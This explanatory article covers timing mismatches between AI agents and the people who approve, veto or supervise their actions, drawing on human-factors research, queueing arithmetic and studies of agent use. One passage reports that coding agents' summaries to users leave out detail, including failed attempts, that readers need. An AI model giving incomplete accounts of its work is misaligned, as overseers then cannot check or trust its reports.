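# Timing mismatches between AI agents and human decision-makers

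## How long people and AI agents take, and how the gap causes failures

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, with or without a person watching. It might search a company's files, run a program, send an email or pay an invoice. Most current agents combine a large language model, which generates text, with software that turns some of that text into actions. People are still expected to set the tasks, answer the agent's questions, approve some of its actions and step in when something goes wrong.

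An AI agent can finish a dozen actions while a person is still reading about the first one, then sit idle until morning because that person has gone home. Sometimes the agent is slower, and its answer arrives too late to use. A "timing mismatch" is any such gap that causes a failure or makes one likely. Psychologists and engineers studied the human side of the problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before language models existed, and much of what they found applies to people working with AI agents.

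### Where an agent's time goes

A turn is the work an agent does from when it receives a human message until it stops or asks a question. *SPORK* (2026), a proposal for speeding up agents, describes the usual loop within a turn. The model reasons in text, writes a tool call, waits for the result and resumes reasoning with the result in view. The turn ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

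One trip round the loop is usually quick. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 0.97 seconds for a call to a simple web tool. But a turn consists of many such trips. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The average turn included roughly nine model calls and eleven tool calls. Half of the turns took less than about 38 seconds, but the average was 4.3 minutes, and one in a hundred ran longer than 43 minutes.

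In those logs, generating text took about 40% of the working time and tools took about 60%. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Some of the tool time may have been spent waiting for a person's permission, because the logs for Claude Code record only when a call went out and when its result came back.

Other kinds of work divide the time differently. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model itself took 71–98% of the running time on its benchmarks. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an agent ran research experiments that used 90% of the running time, and a run could last several hours. Startup took 31–48% of the time on the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026). So there is no single figure for how fast agents are, and the rare slow cases matter more than the typical case to anyone waiting on one. *SPORK* measured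 a median tool wait of 1.19 seconds on a web-browsing benchmark, but one wait in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more. According to *JS²* (2026), as more requests reach a model at once, the main delay inside the model service shifts from writing text to queueing.

### The human decision cycle

The human decision cycle is the time a person responding to an agent takes to notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide and act. Understanding requires regaining situation awareness, a current grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. For someone who has been busy elsewhere, it also includes a resumption lag, the time needed to resume the task. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, similarly divides the work of control-room crews into detection, understanding, decision-making and action. It also includes coordination between teams, which adds time whenever the person who spots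 a problem lacks the authority to deal with it.

People's response times vary enormously. Someone who expects a signal and has a finger on the button can respond in a fraction of a second, while someone reading an unexpected message needs tens of seconds. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median gap before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten exceeded 20 minutes and one in a hundred exceeded 13.9 hours, about the length of an overnight break. The gaps include reading, thinking and typing as well as lunch and sleep, and the logs don't record which is which. Together, the gaps made up 92% of all session time, or 64% if each is capped at one hour.

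Better measurements of how long people take are scarce. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain that evaluations of agents score accuracy but rarely record how long people spend giving feedback. Noticing a problem is probably the hardest stage to bound, because it has no natural upper limit. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an industry survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47% of them. If nobody monitors an agent, people may not notice a problem until the damage appears somewhere else.

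### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first signal and the moment when acting no longer helps. A person can intervene successfully only if

notice + understand + decide + act + transmission ≤ time budget

where transmission is the delay in getting the signal to the person and the response back to the machine.

Suppose an agent that pays a firm's invoices notifies a clerk of each payment and sends the money 60 seconds later unless the clerk objects. One payment is about to go to a fraudster. The clerk takes 40 seconds to notice the message, 25 to work out that the bank details are wrong, 10 to decide, and 5 to find and press the button. Even with instant transmission, that takes 80 seconds, so the agent sends the money while the clerk is still checking the bank details, 20 seconds before the objection arrives.

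People also vary from one occasion to the next, so a window that matches the average is too short. If the clerk's total time is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 110 seconds, the average is still 80, but a 60-second window lets five out of six bad payments through. An 80-second window lets half of them through, and the clerk stops them all only if the window is at least 110 seconds.

The NRC builds this kind of variation into its method for estimating how often operators fail. It splits the probability of failure, P, into two parts. Pc is the chance that people get something wrong although they have enough time. Pt is the chance that the action needs more time than there is. Then

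P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

With a 60-second window, the clerk's Pt is five in six. Suppose the clerk would also misjudge one bad payment in twenty even with unlimited time. P is then about 84.2%. Training that halved the misjudgements would lower P only to 83.8%, whereas extending the window to 110 seconds, without training, would lower it to 5%. These numbers are invented, but in general, better judgement barely improves the results when time is the binding constraint.

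### In the loop and on the loop

The clerk was on the loop, which means that the system acts unless the person watching it intervenes. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They note that an older, influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think this placement obscures a difference in kind, and the clerk's case supports them. At level 5, the same 80 seconds would have been enough to stop the fraud, but each honest payment would have gone out 20 seconds later.

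A slow person in the loop delays the agent's work, while a slow person on the loop misses the chance to intervene. If the clerk goes home for 14 hours, an agent that needs the clerk's approval holds every invoice until morning, but an agent that the clerk only monitors pays all of them, including the fraudulent ones. Which is worse depends on how much harm the delay does and whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

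An approval request is a gate if it lapses when nobody answers, but it is a ten-minute veto window if the action goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, however the button is labelled. Baum and Laux treat even a day-long review as in time if the decisions take effect only afterwards, while someone who reads the logs of completed actions can change only what the system does next. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) argues for choosing the moments at which agents stop for people, but concedes that later review can sometimes be enough, without slowing anything down. Later review seems adequate for a draft or a code change on a separate branch, but not for a payment that nobody can reverse.

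A gate also makes the system wait, but it cannot ensure that the person uses that time to review the request. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight.

Some events happen too fast for any person to respond. *Governing at Machine Speed* gives the example of an intruder who moved from one computer in a network to the next in 27 seconds, and concludes that nobody can notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. The figure comes from a security vendor and describes an attacker rather than a company's own agents, but the same time limit applies to both. A defensive agent that waited for a person's permission to disconnect the machine would also be too slow. People therefore have to decide in advance what the agent should do. In Baum and Laux's example, nobody can correct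 an autonomous car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can set the thresholds that trigger it.

### Why people who only watch are slow to step in

A person on the loop spends most of the time watching. People who only monitor a system take longer to step in, and perform worse when they do, than people who have been running it themselves. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

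*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, based on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm hasn't had that time and can act quickly only on minimal information. Manual skill also fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate just when it needs unusual handling.

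Telling people to watch more closely does not work. According to vigilance experiments cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Also, when a computer decides faster than a person could, and on more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The person monitoring it can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

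Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an experiment in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, automated a navigation task to varying degrees and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people performed best in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions, but that taking them out of that part of the work hurt their recovery when the automation failed.

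*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found only a few studies that had systematically tested the effect of the degree of automation, and their results were somewhat mixed. None of this early work involved language models. Still, it suggests that the first two terms of the time-budget condition vary. A clerk who has seen five hundred correct payments will probably take longer than 40 seconds to notice the next message, and a more reliable agent produces longer runs of correct payments.

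Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a process can fail. If it can fail within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For somewhat slower failures, well-drilled manual responses can give people time to think.

### Four kinds of timing failure

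The person in the payment example missed a fixed deadline, but people can also respond too late when there isn't one. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of software agents that kept working while a person considered what to do. Sometimes another agent with enough authority settled the question before the person had answered. The interface could pause the whole group, but frequent pauses meant that the agents repeatedly had to wait for the person.

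In other cases, the agent responds too late. If a technician must choose within one minute, a diagnosis that takes the agent four minutes is no use, however good it is. Rare slow tool calls and overloaded model services can make an agent miss such deadlines, and a good average response time can hide these delays.

Facts can also change between a person's decision and an agent's action, even when both respond promptly by their own standards. The clerk approves a payment at five o'clock, the supplier cancels the invoice at six, and the agent pays overnight, acting on an approval based on stale information. The time between the clerk reading the information and the agent acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Agents can also rely on stale information when no person is involved. Du and colleagues gave a coding agent rules that could block its actions. The rules blocked 40 actions across 25 tasks,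 26 of them under a rule against relying on tests run before the code had changed.

Finally, requests may arrive faster than people can answer them. A clerk who needs 80 seconds for each payment can handle 45 an hour, so if the agent sends 60, the backlog grows by 15 every hour. People often keep up by reading less. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents quickly produce long, dense output, which makes each review slow. Overload also makes the other failures worse, because a request in a backlog is answered late and its facts become more out of date while it waits.

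### Telling a timing failure from other failures

Many failures between people and agents have causes other than timing. One way to tell whether timing was the cause is to ask whether the same people would have avoided the failure with more time or fresher facts. It was for the clerk with the 60-second window, because another 20 seconds would have saved the money. A clerk who studied the false bank details for an hour and found them convincing made an error of judgement. If the notice gave only a transaction number, more time would not have revealed the payee, and the fault lies in the explanation. When the agent is late, the test is whether people would have acted well if its answer had reached them sooner.

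Du and colleagues found the same distinction in their own system. They replaced a display of the agents' internal workings with plain summaries from an intermediary agent. The people who tried both versions found the summaries much easier to follow, but they still could not decide as fast as the agents moved. Du and colleagues therefore separate "representation mismatch", where the state of the work is hard to understand, from "temporal mismatch", where a person understands it but is too slow to keep up. The evidence is slight, since only four people tried the two versions and all were on the team that wrote the paper, though none had helped build the system.

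The causes can't always be separated. A clearer notice might cut the clerk's reading time from 25 seconds to 5, and the veto would then arrive in the 60th second, just in time. This was a timing failure by the test, but rewriting the notice could be easier than lengthening the window. Routine approval is harder to classify. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless payments in a row may not read the next one, however long it stays on the screen. A longer window would not help that person, but fewer requests might, so "more time" has to include the workload over a whole day as well as the seconds allowed for one answer.

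## Agents waiting for people: Anthropic's study of its own staff

The clerk in the payment example had only one agent to watch. When one person runs several agents at once, most of them have to wait for that person's attention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the more detailed workplace accounts of this problem. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what its agents produce.

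### What Anthropic measured

Wilmers and colleagues drew on logs of agent use, personnel records, calendars, staff surveys, Slack activity, hiring scorecards, counts of finished work and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, the agents that employees were directing worked about six hours for every hour of human work. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to one. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, Wilmers and colleagues counted the time a model or tool was running, left out waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. They included the hours of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. These ratios exclude agents that run without an employee directing them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

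Even so, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) lists the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. For non-technical staff overall, the reading would fill about half the working week. Nobody needs to read every word, so these figures are an upper limit on reading time and don't estimate how long good supervision takes.

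Employees responded partly by building tools to keep track of their agents, including an agent that sorted requests from other agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of sessions, according to an automatic classifier applied to a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The classifier counted planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and writing reusable instructions as meta-work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays coverage in the Guardian, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time. The share of sessions and the share of time can differ, since some sessions take minutes and others take days.

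All of these numbers warrant caution. Anthropic sells the agents, and a finding that they outpace their users makes the product look good. Shortly before an expected stock-market listing, the researchers the Guardian quoted questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic released charts and totals but no raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes some changes hard to attribute to agents. For example, the median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, but larger companies tend to hold more meetings anyway.

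### What the 80% means

The 80% share of waiting is a share of wall-clock time, so it depends on when the clock stops and can overstate the loss. Suppose an agent works for an hour over the course of a day and its user takes an hour in total to reply. Waiting then makes up half of the session. If the user leaves the session open and comes back 14 hours later with one more instruction, waiting makes up 94% of it, although neither worked any differently during the day. The share in the developer logs that Zhu and colleagues collected depends just as much on how time is counted, and Anthropic's figure lies between their capped share of 64% and their uncapped 92%.

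Anthropic's ratios also suggest that many sessions sit open unattended. A six-to-one ratio amounts to 240 agent hours per employee in a 40-hour week. If agents were working for a fifth of the time their sessions were open, those sessions would total 1,200 hours, equivalent to 30 sessions open at once throughout the working week. Few people could follow that many conversations, so it seems more likely that many sessions stay open through nights and weekends, or that much of the work comes from subagents running in parallel within one session.

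A waiting agent may also cost very little, because it generates no text while it waits. Printers sit idle for most of the day too, and nobody tries to keep them busy. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A wait does harm when somebody needs the result or when the facts change in the meantime. The 80% figure includes both harmful and harmless waits.

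Removing people from the process would not keep the model busy either. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another agent approved the plans and merged the finished work. The model was reasoning or writing for only 26% of the night. Tests that operate the app's screens took 33%, and checks and video recordings in a simulated phone took another 33%. Waiting for AI code review took 5%, and unit tests, builds and the managing agent accounted for the rest. The log covers one developer and one app, and perhaps 10% of the time is in the wrong category, mostly because the screen tests are hard to separate from the other simulator work.

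Blahunka's agents were waiting for software, so they did almost no waiting by Anthropic's measure, which counts only waits for a person. Blahunka gave the agents a second simulator so that they could build two features at once, started reviews earlier and ran the full set of tests less often. The next run produced twice as many features. Waits for a person need a different remedy, because a company cannot duplicate someone who understands a project the way it can duplicate a simulator.

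Based on the two sets of figures, a faster model might also save little time. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting for a person, the agent works for 20 minutes. If the model accounts for 26% of that work time, the same share as in Blahunka's log, doubling its speed would shorten the session by less than three minutes.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Engineers who wanted one operator to control several robots studied this problem two decades ago. They called the number of machines that one person can keep supervised at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities: how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops too far, and how long each intervention takes. In simple form,

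fan-out = (time alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to before the first one needs help again. The 1 stands for the first robot.

If each of a programmer's agents works for 10 minutes before it stops and then needs 2 minutes of reading and new instructions, the programmer can deal with five other agents in those 10 minutes, so the fan-out is 6. This leaves no slack, because six 2-minute interventions fill the whole 12-minute cycle.

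The programmer also needs time to switch between tasks and recall what each agent was doing. If this adds a minute, each intervention takes 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave operators a second task to measure how long they could neglect a robot. They used the results to predict how well teams of robots would perform, assuming the robots work independently. That assumption often fails for coding agents. If two agents are changing the same file, the programmer may have to understand what both are doing before answering either.

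*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included the time drones spend waiting for their operator when predicting how many drones one operator can control. A drone may wait while the operator gets reoriented and decides what to do, in a queue while the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs anything. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67% in the simulation, and lost situation awareness caused the most delay. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the waits lowered capacity by 36%.

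Anthropic's 80% figure could include all of these waits, along with meetings and sleep. A better notification would help an employee who hasn't noticed that an agent has stopped, but it would only interrupt someone who is busy with another agent.

Queues form even when the programmer has, on average, exactly enough time for every agent. In a standard queueing model, the six agents still work alone for 10 minutes and need 2 minutes of attention on average, but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. All six agents are working at once 19% of the time, which leaves the programmer with nothing to do. At other times several agents stop together, and on average an agent waits almost three minutes before the programmer turns to it.

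The programmer could reduce the harm from queues by answering the most important request first, but only if they know which one that is. An engineer at Anthropic complained that agents ask for help with the equivalent of opening a juice box as urgently as if someone were bleeding. Hochstein connects this to an older argument in safety research that automation needs some model of what the people around it are doing to interrupt them at sensible times. Without a reliable signal of urgency, the programmer has to open each request to find out whether it could have waited, which makes every intervention longer.

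### Why faster agents can lower the number

Now suppose a new model finishes the same work in 5 minutes instead of 10, while the programmer still needs 3 minutes for each result. The fan-out falls to 5 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 2.7.

| Minutes an agent works alone | Minutes of attention it then needs | Fan-out | Results the person can handle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.3 | 20 |
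| 5 | 3 | 2.7 | 20 |

A programmer who spends 3 minutes on each result can handle at most 20 an hour, however fast the agents are. Faster agents lower the fan-out because fewer of them are needed to reach that limit, but the programmer gets no less done. Adding more agents beyond that point only lengthens the queue.

If the programmer runs eight of the 5-minute agents anyway, attending to all of them takes 24 minutes. Each agent works for 5 of those minutes and spends the other 19, or 79% of the time, waiting for the programmer or being attended to. A figure close to Anthropic's can therefore come from a person who never takes a break but runs too many agents, or from a person who runs one agent and checks on it every 25 minutes. The first person could reduce the waiting without reducing output by starting fewer agents, while the second has time to spare and could run more.

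Better agents can still raise the fan-out if they work alone for longer without needing more attention afterwards, for example by asking fewer questions. But longer runs often produce more to review. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and the result takes 10 minutes to check, the fan-out is 4. That is lower than for the original agents, which stopped every 10 minutes and needed 2 minutes of attention.

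The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the supervision. A programmer who skims each result in 30 seconds instead of studying it for 2 minutes raises the fan-out from 6 to 21, and people who approve almost every action an agent proposes may be doing something similar. Time alone is also hard to measure. For a robot, Olsen and Goodrich tied it to a drop in performance. For a coding agent, it is easiest to measure the time until the agent stops, but an agent can misunderstand its task in the first minute and keep working for another nine. The ten minutes would then overstate how long the programmer can safely leave it alone.

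### Faster reading and slower decisions

One way to raise the fan-out without lowering quality is to make each agent's work quicker to understand. Du and colleagues tried this in *Relic*, the 2026 study that distinguished information people cannot read quickly from decisions they cannot make quickly. They built three interfaces to a group of software agents. In the first, a person joined the group as an ordinary member and had to work out which tasks mattered, what was blocked and who was responsible for each decision. The second added a "secretary" agent that could take on delegated work, but still displayed most of the group's internal records. In the third, the person dealt mainly with the secretary, which gave short updates, asked for decisions when it needed them and supplied the underlying evidence on request.

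Four colleagues compared the third interface with the second, and with the third they no longer had to search the agents' records for problems that needed their attention. In terms of fan-out, the secretary reduced reading time but not decision time. If getting oriented and reading take two of the programmer's three minutes, a perfect summary might save both, but the remaining minute would still limit the programmer to 60 decisions an hour.

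Du and colleagues therefore argue that designers must also settle what agents do while they wait for a decision. Agents could wait only before irreversible actions and continue with work that someone can undo later. They could slow down some of the work, or let another authorised member decide after a deadline. Continuing with reversible work seems the most promising, because it lets agents work usefully alone for longer without hurrying anyone. However, Du and colleagues offer these policies as possibilities, and their small comparison did not test them against each other.

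Summaries also leave things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) posed thousands of questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as what an agent had tried and which risks remained. Readers with the full record of the work recovered 92.7% of the answers, compared with 52.0% for readers who had only the agents' reports to the user. Most often, the reports mentioned the relevant point but gave too little detail. Even at the end of 30 successful repairs, the gap was 34.8 percentage points.

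The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked. That favours an interface like Relic's third, which gives a short summary and more detail on request. But people ask for details only when they suspect that something is missing, and a report that omits a failed attempt gives its reader no reason to ask about it. A summary can therefore raise the fan-out as skimming does, by hiding some of what the person was supposed to check.

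### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff are unusual because they build the agents they use and feel strong pressure to use them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports the company's interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This would make sense if human attention were scarce in those businesses too, but interviews cannot measure how scarce it is.

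Independent economists have better evidence on what happens to the extra work that agents produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to releases, the versions that developers package for users.

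The gains shrank at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it. Adopting AI tools up to and including agents that work unattended raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects that a developer worked on by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. The gap was even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the shared code) and 20% more releases.

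Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage requires. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on both inputs, output is

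(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but in any version of the model with an elasticity this low, more code cannot raise output beyond a fixed ceiling.

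Two checks support the comparison. Adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends beforehand, and the method passed placebo tests with coding tools that do not use AI. But Demirer and colleagues measured what developers produced and did not measure how long work waited for them. Review queues would explain the pattern, but it would also appear if developers put more changes into each release or used the agents for code that was never worth releasing. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, through users' ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

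App store data gives some support to the less flattering explanations. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the store for Chrome extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users need more time to find them, and the data doesn't show which. If many are poor, faster review would mainly help developers release more software that hardly anyone uses.

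## People waiting for agents: what short waits do to attention

Someone who gives an agent a task often waits a minute or two for it to finish, which is a long time to stare at a screen but not long enough to start anything demanding. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call these gaps "micro-waits". They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day, and then had 16 other people test a tool for filling the wait.

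### Why people neither watch nor leave

Wait times depend on the job. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer said runs on production software usually took a few dozen seconds to a minute, while another's prototypes took 20 to 25 minutes.

The people Pu and colleagues interviewed complained more about not knowing how long a wait would last than about its length. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". People could start other work during a half-hour wait or stay put for a ten-second one, but if they don't know which to expect, they may choose wrongly. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the length of each wait from the start of the run, but its predictions tended to be too long and were not accurate enough to use. They suspect that agent runs are harder to predict than older slow jobs, such as compiling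 a program, because agents branch and backtrack.

Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, where they could spend longer than they intended.

Watching sometimes let people catch mistakes, as when one person saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the agent's running log of its reasoning and actions too dense to follow, and could not pick out the decisions that mattered. A participant without a technical background gave up and trusted the agent. Another often failed to notice when the agent finished, even while watching for it.

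Watching an agent seems to help more when people can understand what it is doing. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an agent that operated web pages. Some had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and noticed the omission only when they saw the agent selecting one they didn't want. They could then correct it straight away.

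### What happens after ten seconds

Robert Miller proposed limits on acceptable computer response times in 1968, Stuart Card and colleagues added to them in 1983, and Jakob Nielsen turned them into widely used rules of thumb in 1993. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) summarise the limits in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about a second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. These limits are approximate and vary with the task. Someone dragging an object across a screen notices delays that would seem like a natural pause in a conversation.

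When Pu and colleagues timed people using agents without special support, the median wait was 76 seconds, more than seven times the longest of these limits. People probably did not keep their attention on the agent for that long.

The limits suggest when people's minds wander, but not how hard it is to return to a task. *Memory for Goals* (2002), by the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton, proposes an explanation in which each goal has a level of activation in memory and the most active goal directs what a person does. When the person turns to something else, the activation of the suspended goal decays. Rehearsing the goal slows the decay, and a cue such as a half-written sentence can revive the goal. The account predicts a delay before the person resumes the task, called the resumption lag, which should be longer after a long interruption or one that left no chance to rehearse.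 Later laboratory experiments supported the account.

On this account, a minute spent glancing at a calendar should disrupt an agent's user less than a minute spent on a difficult question from a manager. The agent may also remove the cues, because the page looks different when the user returns. In *The Prompt-Wait-Evaluate Loop* (Dargo, 2026), a software developer describes having to rebuild a mental picture of the problem after every wait, and also having to read code that someone else wrote. Dargo cites a 2011 study by Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber of 86 programmers, who resumed coding within a minute after only one in ten interruptions.

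Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent also differs from an ordinary interruption because the task can change while the user is away. A half-written report stays as it was until its author returns, but an agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so its user has to keep checking on it while doing something else. Six of the 16 people in their experiment described this extra demand on their attention, and one said that "your vigilance is everywhere".

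### Where "23 minutes to refocus" comes from

Dargo also repeats a popular claim that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain the same depth of focus after an interruption. The number comes from research by Gloria Mark at the University of California, Irvine, but it doesn't measure how long people take to regain that focus.

In Gallup's 2006 interview *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, Mark described following 36 office workers for three days and timing everything they did to the second. The workers resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and typically worked on about two other tasks in between. That average includes the interruption and the other tasks, so it doesn't show how long the workers needed to concentrate again once they returned.

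These absences can vary widely. In an earlier study, *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) observed 24 people at an outsourcing company and found an average absence of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of almost 55 minutes. That spread suggests that a minority of very long absences pulled the average up. The average also leaves out the 23% of interrupted work that nobody resumed that day.

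Mark's 2008 slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking*, still give 23 minutes as the time until people resumed the work. The meaning changed in retelling, and UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a short notice about a Forbes article, describes the 23 minutes as the time needed to "fully regain focus".

The original finding is still relevant to agents, because an agent that finishes after 76 seconds sits idle for almost 24 minutes if its user stays away for 25. But a user who has moved on to two other tasks needs a reason to come back, or a reason not to leave, rather than the better reminders of what the task was about that would help a user with a slow memory.

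The workers whom Mark and colleagues observed found it disruptive to switch to a different project, but often welcomed interruptions about the project they were already working on. This suggests giving people another part of the same task to work on while they wait.

### A side chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues built such a tool, called Sidecar. It adds a second chat window beside the agent's own. A language model reads the agent's log and lists choices the agent has made that the user's instructions left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. The user can ask questions and draft the next instruction in the side chat, but it cannot change the agent's work.

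Eight of the 16 participants made short promotional videos, and the other eight built small web tools, such as a page for assigning dishes to guests at a shared meal. Each person did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and one without, and the order varied. Pu and colleagues encouraged them to act as they normally would while waiting, including doing other things. The participants then rated both experiences on seven-point scales.

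| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted" (median rating) | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress during the wait | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered new alternatives | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

All five differences in the ratings remained statistically significant after a correction for asking 11 questions. Six participants said they found unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. But ratings for understanding what the AI was doing rose only from 4.5 to 5, which could easily be chance.

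Mental demand doubled partly because participants thought more about the task, which was welcome, and partly because they had to interpret Sidecar's suggestions and relate them to the main chat. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but found that new suggestions arrived while they were still following up the last one.

The results favour keeping people on the task, but they do not show whether doing so improved the work. Pu and colleagues collected ratings, logs and interviews but did not score the finished videos and web tools. The sessions lasted about an hour, and five participants said novelty contributed to their interest. The logs also missed some distractions, such as when one participant kept the agent's tab open while using a phone.

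The time away from the agent wasn't all wasted, either. Without Sidecar, one participant used a wait to answer a manager's questions, and others might have benefited from a rest. Pu and colleagues say that not every wait needs filling, and the doubled mental demand is a reason to take that seriously for someone who waits for agents all day.

### How much of a task is waiting

Huq and colleagues measured how long people and agents each spent on web tasks. On ten standard tasks, the agent's actions averaged 93.1 seconds and the person's 23.9. On tasks that participants chose, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. The agent therefore took about 80% of the time in both cases, whereas in the Anthropic sessions in which people were slower, agents spent 80% of the time waiting for them. One difference is that Huq and colleagues timed people working through one task at a time, while many of Anthropic's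 sessions probably stayed open unattended.

If the agent in the standard tasks worked twice as fast, the average task would take about 70 seconds instead of 117, a saving of 40%. Other tasks offer less to gain. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) splits the time for an AI-assisted task into three parts:

total time = writing the prompt + generating the response + reading the response

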